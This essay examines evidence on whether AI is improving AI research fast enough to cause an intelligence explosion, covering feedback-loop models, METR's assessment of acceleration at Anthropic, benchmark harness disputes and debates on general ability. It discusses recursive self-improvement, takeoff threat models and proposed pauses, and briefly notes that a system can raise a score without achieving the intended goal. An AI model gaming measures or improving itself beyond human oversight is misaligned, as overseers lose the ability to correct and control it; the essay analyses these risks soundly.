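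**Money.** The bottlenecks in computing matter less if income from AI pays for more of it. AI companies can earn more from better models, spend the income on chips, and use the chips to produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues include such loops in a fuller version of their model but have not calibrated it. Some arithmetic suggests the effect could be large. If the research loop is at 0.56, the economic loops have to supply the other 0.44 for the overall loop to sustain itself. They do so once an extra ECI point raises an AI company's income by about 7%, counting only the chips for training and assuming, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that investment in chips rises in proportion to income.

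That would be a less self-contained kind of acceleration, because it would rely on investors, chip makers and power companies. Thorstad's point about mines, factories and energy applies fully to it. It would also depend on local governments and residents, whose opposition helped to end at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

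## Would the change be abrupt?

A self-sustaining loop could still take decades to change much. The growth equation in the previous section makes progress look more sudden than it could be, because it assumes that every improvement immediately starts helping with the next one. Developers first have to train a model, test it and put it to work. Ord calls the time for one loop the generation time, and shows that growth can be singular only if this time shrinks towards zero.

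### Fast growth that stays finite

In the earlier table, ability started at 1 and, with an exponent of 1.5, passed every finite level at year 2. Suppose the gains arrive twice a year instead of continuously, and ability at the start of each half-year sets the size of the gain. Ability then goes from 1 to 1.5, 2.4, 4.3 and, at year 2, 8.8. By year 4 it is about 4,100. This is still faster than exponential growth, but ability is finite on every date.

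Any fixed generation time also rules out a singularity. Only finitely many trips around the loop fit in before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite no matter how quickly the gains grow. In Ord's most extreme example, a system at level A gains e^A on its next trip. Ability then grows as a tower of exponentials, and each trip adds one exponential to the tower, but ability is still finite at any given date.

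Continuous models can also produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, ability grows as an exponential of an exponential. Ord suggests this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number. Only a very narrow range of equations behaves this way, and a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find could push growth out of that range. But once each trip around the feedback loop takes time, this kind of growth becomes the default form of an explosion.

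Ord states the exact condition as a theorem. Let T_n be the time that the nth trip takes and ΔA_n the ability it adds. Then

A(t) has a singularity if and only if ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n = +∞

A singularity requires infinitely many trips to fit into a finite time and their gains to add up without limit. If the trips' times add up to infinity, only finitely many trips finish before any given date. If the gains add up to a finite number, ability never rises past a fixed level. When the total time is finite and the total gain is infinite, ability passes every level before that total time is up.

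A huge gain per trip can't compensate for generation times that shrink too slowly. Suppose the nth trip takes 1/n of a year. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, grows without limit, because the third and fourth terms together exceed 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. There is then no singularity, even if every trip multiplies ability by 2^A. If the nth trip instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the times add up to about 100.6 years. A singularity then arrives after that time even if the nth trip adds only 1/n to ability, because those gains also add up without limit.

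News about AI usually gives a doubling time, which combines how long each generation of models takes with how much it improves on the last. If a developer finishes one model a year, and successive models are 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as able as the one before, the doubling time falls from twelve months to six, four and then three. If the pattern continued, the doubling time would keep falling towards zero, but a singularity would still be impossible because each generation takes a year.

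### Solomonoff's doublings

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a simple model of an intelligence explosion. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals. If AI could do all the work behind those doublings, he reasoned, each doubling would double the speed of the AIs doing the work and so halve the time to the next one. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and the whole infinite series would finish after four years.

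Now add a floor, so that no doubling can take less than a month. The table compares the two cases.

| Speed, relative to the start | Reached without a floor | Reached with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| 8 times | Month 42 | Month 42 |
| 32 times | Month 46.5 | Month 46.5 |
| 64 times | Month 47.3 | Month 47.5 |
| 128 times | Month 47.6 | Month 48.5 |
| 4,096 times | Month 47.99 | Month 53.5 |
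| Every finite level | Month 48 | Never |

The two versions are almost identical for nearly four years. At month 48, speed has gone to infinity in the version without a floor and is 64 times the starting speed in the version with one. But with the floor, speed then doubles every month, which multiplies it by 4,096 each year, so the floor gives anyone worried about the singularity little reason to relax.

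The minimum doubling time matters much more. If it were six months, speed would be 16 times its starting level at year 4 and would only quadruple each year after that.

Ord thinks some floor is very likely. The loops that could improve AI run at very different speeds. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, designing a better way to train a model takes months, and rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds. He expects the quick loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because they cover only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

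Nobody outside the laboratories knows the present generation time well. Limited evidence comes from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Training runs can overlap, however, so the time between finished models can be shorter than the generation time. Ord proposes that governments require leading developers to report their generation times.

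### A climb in phases

If the generation time has a minimum and ability has a maximum, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine speed and the growth rate climbs, making this the only phase of faster-than-exponential growth. Once the generation time can't fall any further, progress becomes exponential again, but much steeper than before. It eventually levels off as the technology approaches some limit.

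So the acceleration may end quite early, before most of the change has happened. Ord adds that even a one-time speed-up would be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it again, the world would get a decade of progress every year, and safety research and public debate would have to keep up.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to quantify this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model depends on how much AI speeds up software research when it first automates the work, how quickly returns then diminish, and how far software is from its ultimate limits. They guessed that such an explosion had about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. On these figures, Ord's tenfold speed-up is possible but not the expected case. They chose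 the inputs largely by judgement, since nobody has observed fully automated AI research. Even their faster outcome would take months, which Bostrom would call a moderate takeoff rather than a fast one.

People inside the leading companies take the possibility seriously. In September 2026 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio published a joint warning with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. They gave it a conditional title, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

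### What a curve can prove

People on both sides of this debate read too much into charts, since neither a rising curve nor a steady one is enough to establish whether an explosion is under way or still to come.

Suppose an AI's ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after that, and so on. After a year it has risen about 310-fold. Its value is finite on every date, although someone with the standard growth equation in mind would conclude that it is heading for infinity. Ord's theorem shows that whether growth is singular depends on the entire future course of the generation times and gains. No chart could therefore show whether growth is singular, because a chart covers only a finite stretch of the past.

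A curve can also bend upwards without AI improving itself. Developers may have found a better training method or bought more chips, or the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

A steady curve is also weak evidence against an abrupt change, because accelerating growth can start slowly. In Solomonoff's model, the first doubling takes two years. And public charts leave out the models that companies use internally, an omission that mattered a great deal in 2026.

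Measurements are still useful, though they are much more informative when someone can explain why a trend changes. Ord treats evidence of strong enough returns over some range as a reason to expect an explosion, and evidence that returns are too weak as a reason not to. He also wants to know whether those returns are rising and how far the generation time can fall.

### The public record since 2024

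AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index, the ECI, began rising about 90% faster in April of that year. METR's time horizon accelerated by about 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures by fitting several kinds of curve to past data and checking how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

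Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to the growing use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. That explanation doesn't involve a self-improving loop. It also fits the later data, in which the best ECI score has risen by a fairly steady 14 to 15 points a year, with no second acceleration.

A straight line on this index is equivalent to exponential growth in training compute. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, a gain of 6.5 points was equivalent to using about 2.7 times as much training compute. At that rate, gaining 14 or 15 points a year is equivalent to a nine- or tenfold increase in training compute every year.

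The division of labour has changed much more abruptly than the scores. Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated these data and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

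The extrapolation deserves little weight because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how fast research progresses. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but the rest are bottlenecks, research may barely speed up.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and drew on about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

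METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

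That interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

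METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without that contribution, Anthropic would be progressing at nearly 1.2 times the old pace, so AI would be multiplying the pace by about 1.6 rather than 2.

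Anthropic's employees gave far higher numbers in informal polls on the company's chat system. They estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's productivity gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

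METR also listed ways its estimate could mislead. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate broader improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data for the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work, and it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

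Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the decision. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

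Including the unreleased models changed the result noticeably. An estimate from before METR added the newest internal models was about 1.7. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

METR measured a change from one average rate to another. A one-time step to a faster pace would produce that result, and so would the early part of a continuing acceleration. To tell which happened, someone would have to show whether the rate has kept rising since October 2025.

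### Anthropic's shifting answer

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks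 from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling caused by AI, and its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, the company announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it based the decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models.

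The two November statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is a forecast. But the announcement is weaker evidence of acceleration than it sounds, because it only reports that a company expects progress to be twice as fast. Even if that happened, it would fall far short of a loop that keeps accelerating without outside help.

### From a doubled pace to a runaway loop

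Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the doubling implies a much larger change in the research itself.

Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If the two had contributed equally and only algorithmic progress sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on research labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of computing stays on its earlier trend, research labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, she estimates, AI may have to multiply research labour by about ten just to maintain the new pace.

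She notes that this agrees well with the twelvefold gain that employees reported in polls. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR put little trust in those polls and her own figure depends heavily on the assumed weights.

Cotra's calculation also gives a reason to doubt a sudden takeoff. If ten times the labour produces only twice the progress, most of the gain in labour is lost before it speeds up AI. By the same formula, and ignoring that easy ideas run out, a hundred times the labour would make algorithms improve ten times as fast and AI as a whole about 5.5 times as fast. She expects the labour gain itself to keep growing as models improve, and if it compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether takeoff is sudden depends on whether the labour gain grows faster than the losses.

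Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, argued in September 2026 that the losses outweigh the gains. He wrote that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure of strength matches the one in the previous section, where the threshold is 1, the loop's strength is now between 0.1 and 0.2, close to the lower results in that section.

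Naam relies on diminishing returns and on how little research AI can do alone. In OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, its models succeeded without human help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than fifteen minutes. Their success rate was 80% at a task length of about fifteen minutes, and July's results were close to the average for the year so far. From the ECI benchmark scores of OpenAI's recent models, Naam had derived expected lengths of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and eleven for GPT-6 Astra, which are 16 and 44 times what OpenAI saw. He grants that the two sets of figures come from different tasks.

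This is good evidence that AI can't yet run a laboratory, but weak evidence about whether AI speeds up research. Anthropic's index also found no cases of AI completing research tasks autonomously. However, METR's interviewees said the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, and an assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save a lot of time.

Naam's argument also rested on his seeing no sign that AI progress was accelerating. Two months later METR reported one, from data he could not have had. The acceleration surprised people who were not sceptics, too. According to thezvi, the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

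Naam's main claim still holds despite this, because a loop well below the threshold can double the pace of research. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar view. They found that AI progress had accelerated while each further gain required more resources than the last, and their own model gave some evidence that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies, in effect, that AI research resembles mathematics closely enough for AI to master it just as quickly. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

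### Abrupt effects from steady progress

The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, doubts that the dispute matters as much as both sides think. In November 2026 he argued on his blog Noahpinion that if an explosion is possible, slowing AI down would only postpone it. Halving the rate of progress might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could organise one. He also doesn't expect research on making AI safe to keep up once an explosion has started.

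In this argument, nobody can intervene once the explosion begins. But Ord describes an explosion as many cycles, and a cycle that needs weeks of training gives a developer or a government a chance to stop before the next one. Ord mentions limits on how much capability may rise in a month, and mandatory pauses at set levels. A few extra years could also be more useful than Smith suggests if people used them to prepare such rules.

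His other argument is stronger. In about three years, AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. If the present rate continues, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. Whether that progress qualifies as an explosion may make little difference to someone whose work or security depends on the outcome.

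Smith also questions whether smooth progress in AI would have smooth effects. Firms tend to adopt a technology when it becomes good enough to pay for itself, and the local productivity gain then comes and ends quickly. He cites studies that found this pattern with electrification and computer-controlled machines. If an AI handles 70% of insurance claims correctly and steadily improves by five percentage points a year, an insurer that needs 90% would change nothing for three years and reorganise the whole department in the fourth.

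## Do high scores on tasks amount to general ability?

The single-AI scenario also requires the system's ability to be general. Nearly all the evidence on the pace of progress comes from well-specified tasks, so it doesn't settle whether this is the case. A company could double its progress on such tasks while its models stayed poor at everything else.

Narrow performance is success at a particular kind of task under test conditions. General ability means matching or exceeding people across most intellectual work, including work that nobody prepared the system for. A chess program has only narrow performance. Current language models are harder to judge because they score well on so many tests.

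### Learning speed and the missing ladder

François Chollet, whose 2017 essay argued against an intelligence explosion, proposed a definition of intelligence in 2019. Ord summarises it as the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. Intelligence is then measured as capability per unit of input, where inputs include training data, computing power and any knowledge the designers built in. Suppose one system needs ten hours of practice to reach a certain level at a new game and another needs ten thousand. A test that records only their final scores would rank them equally, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent.

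By this definition, a system can score highly on many tasks without having much general ability. A developer can train it in one skill after another by collecting examples of each, and it may be no better at learning the next one. However, a system that learns inefficiently can still be a dangerous rival. If it needs a thousand times as much practice as a person but can get that practice in a week on a large stock of chips, it still acquires the skill. Needing more practice is a serious handicap only where practice is scarce, as in a war or a negotiation that happens once.

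In *The AI Cargo Cult*, a WIRED essay, Kelly (2017) rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is less capable in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also expects engineering trade-offs to stop any one system from beating people at everything, since a general-purpose tool can't outperform specialised ones.

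If intelligence has many dimensions, whether minds can be ranked depends on how closely those dimensions are related. Suppose two minds are compared on ten abilities, and each mind is equally likely to be ahead on any of them. If the abilities are unrelated, one mind leads on all ten in only 2 × (1/2)^10 of cases, or 1 in 512, so almost no pair of minds has a clear order, as Kelly says. If the abilities rise and fall together, one mind will often lead on all ten, and it is then useful to call that mind smarter.

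Kelly's claim about trade-offs has held up poorly. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind current language models, to improve translation. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) notes that it also proved very good at predicting text and generating images. Reasoning models similarly spread from school mathematics and simple coding to many other uses. The trade-offs of generality have been much smaller than Kelly expected, though this doesn't prove that one system can be best at everything.

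People aren't best at everything either. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* notes that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and that rabbits are better at telling sounds apart. Humans still took over the planet. An AI with odd gaps in its abilities could also be a formidable opponent, as long as it didn't lack the abilities that decide the contest.

### Scores that rise together

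Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even in quite different subjects. Epoch AI's capabilities index relies on this, because giving each model a single score would be of little use if models ranked differently from test to test. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is strong across several fields. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* lists scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 64.6% on a set of scientific tasks. On a software test, Astra scored 57.9%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 55.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 37.3%.

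Psychologists see a similar pattern in people's test results and treat it as evidence of a general factor in intelligence. For AI, the pattern counts against the strongest form of Kelly's view, in which abilities have little to do with each other, but it falls well short of showing general ability.

Models' scores on two tasks can be perfectly correlated even if every model is bad at one of them, because a correlation depends only on how the scores differ from model to model. Suppose three models score 20%, 50% and 80% in mathematics and 2%, 5% and 8% at editing video. The correlation is perfect, but the best model fails at 92% of the editing jobs.

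The pattern also has more than one possible cause. More computing power may improve some shared ability that helps with every task. But developers may also be adding training material for each popular test every year, in which case separate skills would rise together without any improvement in a shared ability. The spread of transformers and reasoning models to new uses favours the first explanation. A better test would use work that no developer had trained for, but such work is hard to find once a benchmark becomes well known. Benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks that are easy to mark, so even a strong correlation among them is weak evidence about work whose quality takes months to judge.

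Sceptics can misread scores too. In November 2025, El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that current models "remain narrow". As a sign of diminishing returns, he cited annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But no score can exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink near the top. Halving the error rate from 20% to 10% adds ten points, and halving it again adds only five.

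### One model, two scores

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is designed to test something closer to learning. Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it. A model enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

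On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the state of the game, controls what the model keeps from earlier turns, and carries out the action the model chooses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next.

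OpenAI had already complained about this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different columns. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol in the first column and 2.6 times as high in the second, though OpenAI ran Sol's test for the second column itself and the two set-ups may differ.

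Keeping Astra's reasoning raised its score more than increasing its reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also reports that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the small units of text a model processes) on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting solved in both harnesses. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, compared with about $26,000 for the lower score.

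The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing companies, since every model gets the same help. The 99.9% is a better guide to what someone could do with Astra, because anyone who wanted its full ability would turn on the extra memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet's rule excludes harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings that every customer can use. He accepts that companies will use different settings, as long as they report the settings and the cost.

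A benchmark can understate ability as well as overstate it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official harness. Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI kept its reasoning and let it summarise earlier material.

Astra's result is strong evidence that it can learn a small, unfamiliar game quickly. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, according to ASCII.jp. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, called this effectively human parity on the benchmark. By Chollet's definition, the result is incomplete evidence of general ability, because the action count leaves out everything that went into training Astra.

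ARC Prize itself does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of artificial general intelligence, since the games are closed worlds. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, agrees. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed that Astra wrote itself a compact symbolic description of each game, including details such as which way a mechanism pointed and how long its parts were. But he doesn't know how robust this ability is, and he expects Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

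### What a long time horizon leaves out

METR's time horizon has a different weakness. The usual figure allows a 50% failure rate, which few employers would accept from a worker.

Suppose a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, and that any failure ruins the task. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

P(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the failure rate. The 50% horizon is ln 2/λ and the 80% horizon is ln 1.25/λ, so the second is always 0.223/0.693, or 0.32, of the first. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, which implies an 80% horizon of at least 5 hours. The measured 80% figure was about 3 hours.

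The model therefore failed at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate predicts. This is probably because tasks differ in kind as well as length, and the model cannot do some of them, however short they are. For instance, a model that could never do 11% of the tasks and failed at a rate of 3.6% per hour on the rest would fit both figures. The table compares the two explanations, assuming the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours.

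| Success rate required | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, 11% impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| 85% | 3.8 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | None |

The second explanation is only one of many that fit two data points. The 50% figure is rough because METR's tasks don't go beyond 16 hours. The last row still matters to anyone planning to leave a model unsupervised. A user can get 99% reliability by cutting the work into short pieces if the failure rate is constant, but this may not help at all if the model can't do some kinds of task.

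Even an infinite time horizon would mean only a 100% success rate on the tasks measured, not unlimited ability. Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, which engineers use for machines. If the failure rate is constant, an AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours succeeds on 95.8% of one-hour tasks. That rises to 99.6% with a horizon of 160 hours and 99.96% with one of 1,600 hours.

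An infinite time horizon would therefore mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested, however long they are. That would be a huge commercial achievement, but not unlimited intelligence. Ord points out that such a system might still be unable to keep learning on the job, learn from few examples, or be creative. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with far less computation.

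### Closer to real work

AI agents look less capable on tests that resemble real jobs. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, since a system that succeeded half the time would fail both a quarter of the time. But they do show that agents can complete the engineering without producing research that specialists accept.

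AI companies' own tests show similar unevenness. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally do better on optimisation problems in AI research than people given 8 to 40 hours, but have low success rates on complex debugging. In an optimisation problem, the model can make a change, check the score and try again, whereas in debugging it may first have to find out what is wrong.

The most useful evidence would come from office work. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence by economically valuable work and has a benchmark of such work, GDPval, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that the company published no GDPval result for Astra. A missing result doesn't imply a bad one, but Astra's high score on games can't replace evidence about office work.

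Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives in 2026, and nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These answers are weak evidence about AI's ability, because firms can take years to adopt a tool that already works, and the best current models were not available for much of the earlier three-year period.

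In a 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, the head of a Princeton team that evaluates AI agents says the public tends to take rising benchmark scores as a sign that agents will soon replace everyone's job. His team studies what else has to be true before an agent is useful at work. He takes recursive self-improvement seriously, but he doesn't think any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

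Even people who expect superintelligence soon accept much of this. Patel thinks current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence because it can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. He once expected otherwise. In *Grant Sanderson*, he recalls asking Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person could. Sanderson said winning gold would be just another benchmark. AI reached that standard in 2025, and Patel now thinks Sanderson was right.

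### The loop may need only one skill

This may matter less than it seems, because a self-improvement loop only requires an AI that can improve AI, even if it can't edit video.

Cunningham and colleagues build this into their model by splitting capability in two. Narrow capability, C₁, is whatever helps to find better algorithms. Broad capability, C₂, is what raises output in the wider economy. Only C₁ feeds back into research, so C₂ doesn't appear in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration at all. If E stands for the total strength of the research loop, algorithms accelerate when E exceeds 1. Broad capability accelerates only if

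E + s > 1

where s describes how the link from better algorithms to broad capability changes as algorithms improve. If 1% more efficiency brings a smaller and smaller percentage gain in broad capability, s is negative. With invented numbers, suppose that E is 1.1 and s is −0.3. The total for broad capability is then 0.8. AI research takes off, while ability at other work continues to improve but at a falling percentage rate.

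The authors think this could happen because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while other practical work may depend on data that developers lack. They also admit that this division is too simple. An acceleration in checkable tasks would probably include AI research and much of mathematics and coding, and might later spread to work that is harder to check.

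For the single-AI scenario, this means that general ability could come after the loop starts, and whether it comes at all depends on s.

### Is AI research as checkable as mathematics?

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to master the narrow skill of AI research and match the best human researchers in a couple of years at most. He says that wherever developers can check answers and give a model thousands of rounds of practice, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He thinks AI research is such a field.

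Patel considers AI research better suited to AI than mathematics is. Ord has argued that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics, which mathematicians value more than settling a long list of conjectures. Patel replies that AI laboratories mostly want methods that work, and few people there mind if a method that trains a better model lacks a theory. Much progress may therefore come from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields, both of which AI is good at. He gives the example of the transformer, published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already in circulation.

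Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* supports part of this by arguing that much of AI research is software engineering, such as finding optimisations and running experiments.

Cindy Wu objects that a researcher has to define a measure before anyone can improve it, a point Patel answers in his follow-up. When a measure is a rough stand-in for what people want, a system can raise its score without achieving the goal. Wu thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague aims into measures that are hard to game in this way.

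Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text kept out of its training, how quickly it masters a new video game, and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. To find out what kind of work improves training data, he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better methods of generating artificial text, work that machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

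This reply works well for the first stage of training but less well for the abilities that current models lack. There is no agreed score for editing a video well or handling a difficult client, and a model that predicts text better might improve at these only slightly. Patel expects general improvements to show up on many measures at once. The history of the transformer makes this plausible, but most of those measures cover abilities that are easy to check.

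Parts of AI research also differ in how easily results can be checked. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking is easy, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new models. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but finding out whether a new design works at full scale may require an expensive training run. If the most important gains appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, AI systems doing this research won't be able to practice finding them thousands of times at low cost.

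The remaining disagreement is over whether skill spreads from checkable work to work that can't be checked. In a 2026 interview, Patel suggested to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that needing checkable tasks meant the models weren't general. Amodei answered that he saw plenty of generalisation, and that even without it AI would be able to do everything that can be checked. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees with him, but adds that models do worse on tasks unlike those they trained on.

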